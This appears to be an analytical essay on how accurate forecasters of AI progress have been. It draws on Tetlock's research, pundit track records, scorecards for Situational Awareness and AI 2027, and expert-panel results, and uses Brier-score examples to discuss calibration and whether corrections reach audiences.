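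Tetlock compared the experts with an imaginary chimpanzee that gives every outcome an equal chance. Metaxas and Leigh recount in *The Predictive Power of Political Pundits* (2013) that the experts did better than the chimp on discrimination, worse on calibration, and only slightly better overall. Their main problem was overconfidence. Tetlock told the radio show Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

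Tetlock divided the experts into foxes and hedgehogs, terms he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. A hedgehog knows one big thing and stretches it to cover new cases, while a fox draws on many smaller ideas and improvises. Foxes consistently made better forecasts, and whether an expert was a fox or a hedgehog mattered far more to accuracy than their political views.

Tetlock (2006) also found in *Expert political judgment* that experts who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (r = .37) and less in the limelight (r = .28). Both correlations are modest. If the scores follow a bell curve, then among the half of experts who argued this way most, about 62 in 100 would also be in the less overconfident half and about 59 in 100 would be in the half with less media attention, compared with 50 in 100 if there were no relationship.

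The correlation between overconfidence and media attention is a separate figure, which would be about .37 × .28, or .10, if balanced thinking were the only thing connecting them. Tetlock thought that causation ran both ways, because confident experts may be more quotable and may also seek more attention. If confident experts get more attention mostly because they seek it, a host who stopped favouring them would still hear from more of them.

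Metaxas and Leigh note that Tetlock measured experts' fame by their Google hits and found no evidence that famous experts were more or less accurate. Yet he told Knowledge at Wharton that the confident storytellers the media flock to are "not nearly as good forecasters" as boring pundits who weigh both sides. Both can be true, since plenty of experts are famous for reasons other than confident storytelling, so it is risky to assume that a popular podcast guest is a bad forecaster.

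Cautious forecasts may also be more accurate in politics than in AI. In the same interview, Tetlock said that people expect more short-term change than happens. An expert who predicts that a government will survive another year will therefore usually be right. But someone who predicted in 2022 that AI benchmark scores would change little would have done badly.

### Predictions on talk shows and All-In

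Tetlock's experts had to answer his questions, but guests on a show can avoid saying anything that might turn out to be wrong. Metaxas and Leigh searched 32 hours of two Australian political talk shows, Insiders and Meet the Press, from the months before the 2007 and 2010 elections. They found only 20 testable predictions, or one every 96 minutes. The 15 on Insiders took up about 45 seconds in total.

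Thirteen of the 20 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 13% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of skill. The predictions also varied in difficulty. Six were about when the prime minister would call an election; one pundit named the exact date, while another said "August or September". Party strategists made four predictions, all favourable to their own side, and got three wrong.

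Most pundits hedged. Paul Kelly, a senior journalist, explained at length why the prime minister would probably keep his job, then added that "you can't rule out the possibility that something might happen". That caveat meant he could not be wrong, whereas a cautious forecaster who gives a probability still can be. Vivid forecasters at least tend to name events and dates, which makes their mistakes easier to find.

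Language models have made this kind of search much easier. In late 2025 the programmer David Schnurr built a system that transcribes episodes of All-In, identifies the speakers, extracts each prediction and searches the web to check whether it came true. Most hosts did little better than a coin flip. David Friedberg had the best overall record and Chamath Palihapitiya the worst, while David Sacks did best on AI. Jason Calacanis improved from 40% right in 2020 to 68% in 2025.

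Schnurr had two models, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1, grade the predictions, and they agreed on 89% of the right-or-wrong verdicts. Two graders who each marked half the predictions right at random would agree on 50%, so the verdicts were fairly consistent. Both models could still make the same mistake, for example if they relied on the same inaccurate news story. The system also leaves out predictions that are too vague to grade or have not come due, which removes most claims about superintelligence.

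Even with perfect grading, the share of predictions that come true is weak evidence of skill unless we know how likely each one was. Suppose one guest predicts that 20 large companies will survive the year and gets 19 right, while another names 20 startups that a rival will buy within the year and gets 6 right. If 98% of large companies survive and rivals buy 2% of startups, the second guest is a remarkable forecaster despite being right only 30% of the time, while the first has shown no skill with a 95% record. Calacanis may have become a better forecaster since 2020 or started making easier predictions.

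The annual State of AI Report (2026) has the same problem. Its editors have graded 69 of their own predictions and counted 33 (48%) as full hits. They argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions are about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. This is reasonable, but to show how well they did, they would need to estimate how unlikely each event was.

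Accuracy also depends on the probability a forecaster states. Tetlock recalled that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning in 2016, while the most overconfident gave 95% or 98%. If forecasts are marked only right or wrong, all of these are equally wrong. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, squares the gap between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores 0.49 and the 98% forecast scores 0.96.

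A fair test of AI forecasters has to measure whether they expected the right direction and speed, whether their probabilities were calibrated, and whether the people who heard a forecast also heard the corrections. A forecaster can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

### Situational Awareness

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) covers eight of Leopold Aschenbrenner's main predictions. Its writer runs a website that tracks those predictions and used Claude for much of the research. In mid-2026, the writer judged three on track, one wrong, two open, and two too early to grade.

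The predictions that were on track were mostly about inputs and general ability. Aschenbrenner expected models to outpace college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, and he expected effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, to grow about tenfold a year. Investment in AI rose even faster than he projected.

The clearest miss was his expectation that open models would fade as American labs kept their best algorithms secret. By mid-2026, DeepSeek and Qwen models were only three to six months behind the leading closed models. This matters for his policy advice because he wanted the US to lock down its labs to keep a lasting advantage. Secrecy protects that advantage for much less time if a similar model is free to download a few months later. One commenter replied that open models were still far enough behind to leave closed labs with a real advantage,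 and the scorecard's writer conceded that open models could keep improving without eliminating it.

The scorecard's grades can also go out of date quickly. The writer gave Aschenbrenner no credit for a projection of about $100 billion in annual AI revenue, citing figures of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic. But in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin (2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion in May. He expected the two companies together to pass $200 billion by the end of the year.

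Aschenbrenner's most famous claim was that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". That deadline is still a year away, and the claim will be hard to score even after it passes, because "strikingly plausible" could mean a 20% chance or a 70% chance.

### AI 2027

AI 2027 contains many more dates and numbers, and its authors have graded it themselves. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that speed, the progress it describes for the 21 months between publication and January 2027 would take about 32 months. The scenario's last year, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

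Some of its claims look like this against later events:

| Claim | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading AI company's annualized revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals in late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
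| China's government merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| AI makes overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast | About April 2027 | About November 2026, by the authors' estimate |

The scenario predicted the SWE-bench score, the $500 billion valuation and China's merger of its AI projects too early, but revenue and the AI-driven speed-up were both ahead of its predictions. The SWE-bench prediction was especially poor, since the best score was already 72% at the time and rose by only 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The scenario was more accurate about the general picture of 2025, including its prediction that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but bungle many real tasks.

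By August, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90% of the scenario's (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Part of this rise may be because it stopped counting the old benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench. The project said its biggest error was its forecast of how much the public would care about AI.

*AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside project, also grades the scenario. AI agents gather evidence each week, and a person approves every change. Its grades are only partly independent because it uses the scenario authors' own grades among its reference points.

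The last row of the table has changed opinions the most. In its study of Anthropic, METR estimated that since October 2025 the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the earlier pace of 1 gives an AI-driven pace of about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this was five months ahead of AI 2027.

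This estimate is less solid than a benchmark score. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a story on a Chinese news site, reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR called the 80% figure a very uncertain guess. It also removed the evidence for its view that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change from the public version. AI 2027 may therefore be ahead of schedule on the measure its authors care about most, but behind on several that are easier to check.

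### Expert panels

The best comparison with more cautious forecasters comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in AI and other subjects, as well as superforecasters, who have exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers.

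Both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
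| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Anyone who predicted rapid progress on these tests on a podcast in 2022 would have done much better than the panels. The panels were too confident rather than too cautious. Giving an Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance means being almost 98% sure that it won't happen. A forecast of 30% would have been more cautious and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.49 instead of 0.95.

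The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.6 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts' greater optimism about technology made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

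Neither group's typical member beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. A podcast guest who knows only that AI has been improving steadily, and predicts that it will continue to, may therefore look as good as an expert.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, including how worried they were about human extinction. Listeners therefore can't yet use a forecaster's good record on benchmarks to decide whether to believe Christiano or someone who dismisses AI takeover as science fiction.

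More recent forecasts have been both too high and too low. Respondents to a survey at the start of 2025 predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also predicted about half the revenue that AI companies actually earned, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track something like the AI 2027 worldview, so the respondents may have been more interested in fast progress than most experts.

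The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel that answers the same questions repeatedly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes asking the panel again about AI's effect on society by 2040, a question first asked in 2025. Repeating a question shows whether forecasters change their minds before the answer is known, which a single podcast interview can't show.

### Sceptics

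Sceptics are harder to grade because many of them don't give dates. Richard Sutton described language models as a dead end, a claim that almost no result could disprove for years. Andrej Karpathy's view that AGI was about a decade away can't be settled until about 2035.

Karpathy was wrong about nearer-term progress, though. In October 2025 he called AI agents "slop", and two months later he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin recalls that several guests on Patel's show that autumn said agents would need a major advance, such as the ability to keep learning on the job, before they could do significant work. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody made that advance, and more computing power and training were enough.

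Forecasters at the company FutureSearch made a more careful case that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive than AI 2027 predicted. After studying the scenario's models with its authors in 2025, they expected delays from research bottlenecks, companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. FutureSearch (2026) reports that the scenario's authors moved towards this view during 2025. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back towards their original forecast. FutureSearch's forecasts for 2025 were closer to what happened, but one of its forecasters now finds many of the scenario's details "scarily close" to reality.

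Wiblin thought the sceptics' best remaining argument was about messy tasks, where goals are unclear and feedback is slow. In July he described an AI-managed café in Stockholm. The AI had hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but in two months it had spent almost $16,000 of its $18,000. It had also ordered 120 eggs, which the café had no way to cook.

Wiblin was less successful on mathematics. An OpenAI model had disproved a well-known conjecture in May, but he thought he could learn little about timelines from the result, and said that the renaissance he once expected in AI mathematics had not arrived, "at least not yet". By November, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Wiblin was not badly wrong, because he had hedged, but he had missed how close this was despite reviewing the evidence carefully.

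### Calibration

The AI Futures Project gives probabilities, so it is easy to see when events surprise it. In August 2026 even Kokotajlo's forecast, the fastest in the group, put less than a 4% chance on AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times by November. If METR's estimates are right, it did. A calibrated forecaster will still occasionally be surprised like this, in fewer than one in 25 such predictions, so a single case proves little. But people who worry that believers in fast progress are overconfident would expect the group's fastest forecast to be too fast, and it was apparently too slow.

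The group's forecasts changed a lot in 2026. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, he gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, everyone on the team thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

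Good forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives. But if their probabilities already reflect everything they know, nobody should be able to predict which way those probabilities will move next. Mowshowitz thinks many people could have predicted the November changes. He asked what the forecasters who made them had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say, given what the labs had already published, and argued that they should have shortened their timelines months earlier. He also worries that some of them have now gone too far, and puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%.

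Grading old forecasts against newer ones can be badly misleading. When AI 2027 came out, the team's model gave December 2028 for superhuman coders, while Lifland's median was 2030 because he suspected the model had flaws. In August 2026, he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate. Three months later, superhuman coders still had not arrived, but he expected AI to replace human researchers in 2027, which would make the model's date too late and his own further off.

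### How fast progress flatters confident forecasters

Suppose that two forecasters answer ten questions about whether AI will reach some level by a certain date. The confident one says 95% every time and the cautious one says 60%. If progress is fast, nine of the ten things happen, and if it is slow, three do. Their average Brier scores would be:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average, if both are equally likely |
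|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (95%) | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Cautious (60%) | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The cautious forecaster has the better strategy, because on average 60% of the events happen. But if progress turns out to be fast, the confident forecaster, who says 95%, has half the cautious one's error and looks much more skilled. Saying 95% would have been the better strategy only if the chance of fast progress had been at least 79% from the start.

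The ten correct answers in this example are weaker evidence than they seem, because the speed of AI progress decides most of them. The same is true of the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament. Someone who expected fast progress for a bad reason would have done well on all four.

Forecasters who expected fast progress were not necessarily just lucky. Aschenbrenner expected it because he thought computing power and algorithms would keep improving at a certain rate, and an outside audit roughly supported his reasoning. A forecaster who is right about both the cause and the result deserves more credit than one who is right only about the result. If the same person was equally sure that open models would fade, and was wrong, listeners can see that confidence and accuracy don't always go together.

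Sceptics would benefit in the same way if progress stalled. In the slow version of the example, someone who said 5% every time would score 0.27 and beat the cautious forecaster's 0.30. In late 2025, when many people thought AI was disappointing, confident sceptics probably looked wiser than they did a few months later.

Successful forecasters may also look better than they are because of how hosts choose guests. If 100 people make bold guesses about AI and a few happen to be right, hosts will want to interview those few, and listeners will hear about an impressive record but not about the other guesses. To judge whether bold forecasters are accurate, researchers would have to choose them before the results were known, as Tetlock did.

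No study has tested whether confident or vivid forecasters are less accurate on AI podcasts, and none of the evidence here measures vividness separately from confidence. Tetlock's findings give some reason to trust confident guests less, but so far confident predictions of both slow and fast AI progress have been wrong. The panels were too sure that progress would be slow, while AI 2027 was too early on several of its most precise claims.

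### Whether corrections reach the audience

Careful corrections to a forecast may never reach most of the people who heard the original. The AI Futures Project has posted several updates since AI 2027, including one in January 2026 to correct common misunderstandings about how its timelines had changed. That post had 65 likes on the project's blog, compared with 165 for the April update and 209 for the November update, which had a headline about an intelligence explosion in 2027. Likes are a poor measure of readership, and the blog's audience may have grown in the meantime. Still, about 166,000 people had watched the original interview with Patel within weeks of its release, and most of them probably don't follow the blog.

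Some corrections are about what a forecast meant. In August 2026 the project admitted it had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its documents implied they did, but some team members had assumed the opposite. The project now gives dates for AI development that goes as fast as technically possible. Anyone who heard one of the dates on a podcast before then could not have known which meaning was intended, because the forecasters had not agreed on one.

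80,000 Hours published its correction on the same podcast as the original episode, where its audience was likely to find it. In January 2026 Wiblin recorded *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode explaining why many people's timelines had lengthened. In July he released a sequel with almost the same title, and began by calling the earlier episode perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". He also withdrew his argument that AI was becoming uneconomical because models needed more and more computing power to answer each question. Later research found that the cost of a successful task had stayed at about 3% of what a person would charge, because the models were also doing bigger tasks.

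Wiblin said in January that he would be "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027. In July he called it imaginable and thought 2028 was plausible. A regular listener would have heard both forecasts, but someone who played only the January episode would have been left with the outdated one.

The November revisions spread quickly. The Chinese news story appeared within two days, and nine days after the update the defence news site Defense One published Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, under a headline about superintelligent AI possibly arriving as soon as next year. That article could reach military officials who had never heard of the podcasts or the blog.

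Other corrections arrive late or are inaccurate. On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. Kokotajlo had shortened his timelines twice since then. Even in February, he had expected full automation of coding in 2029 and superintelligence about a year later, which is hard to reconcile with a 2034 median for AGI. A reader who heard about AI 2027 at its release and then saw Voss's article would have updated seven years in the wrong direction, four weeks before Kokotajlo returned to 2027.
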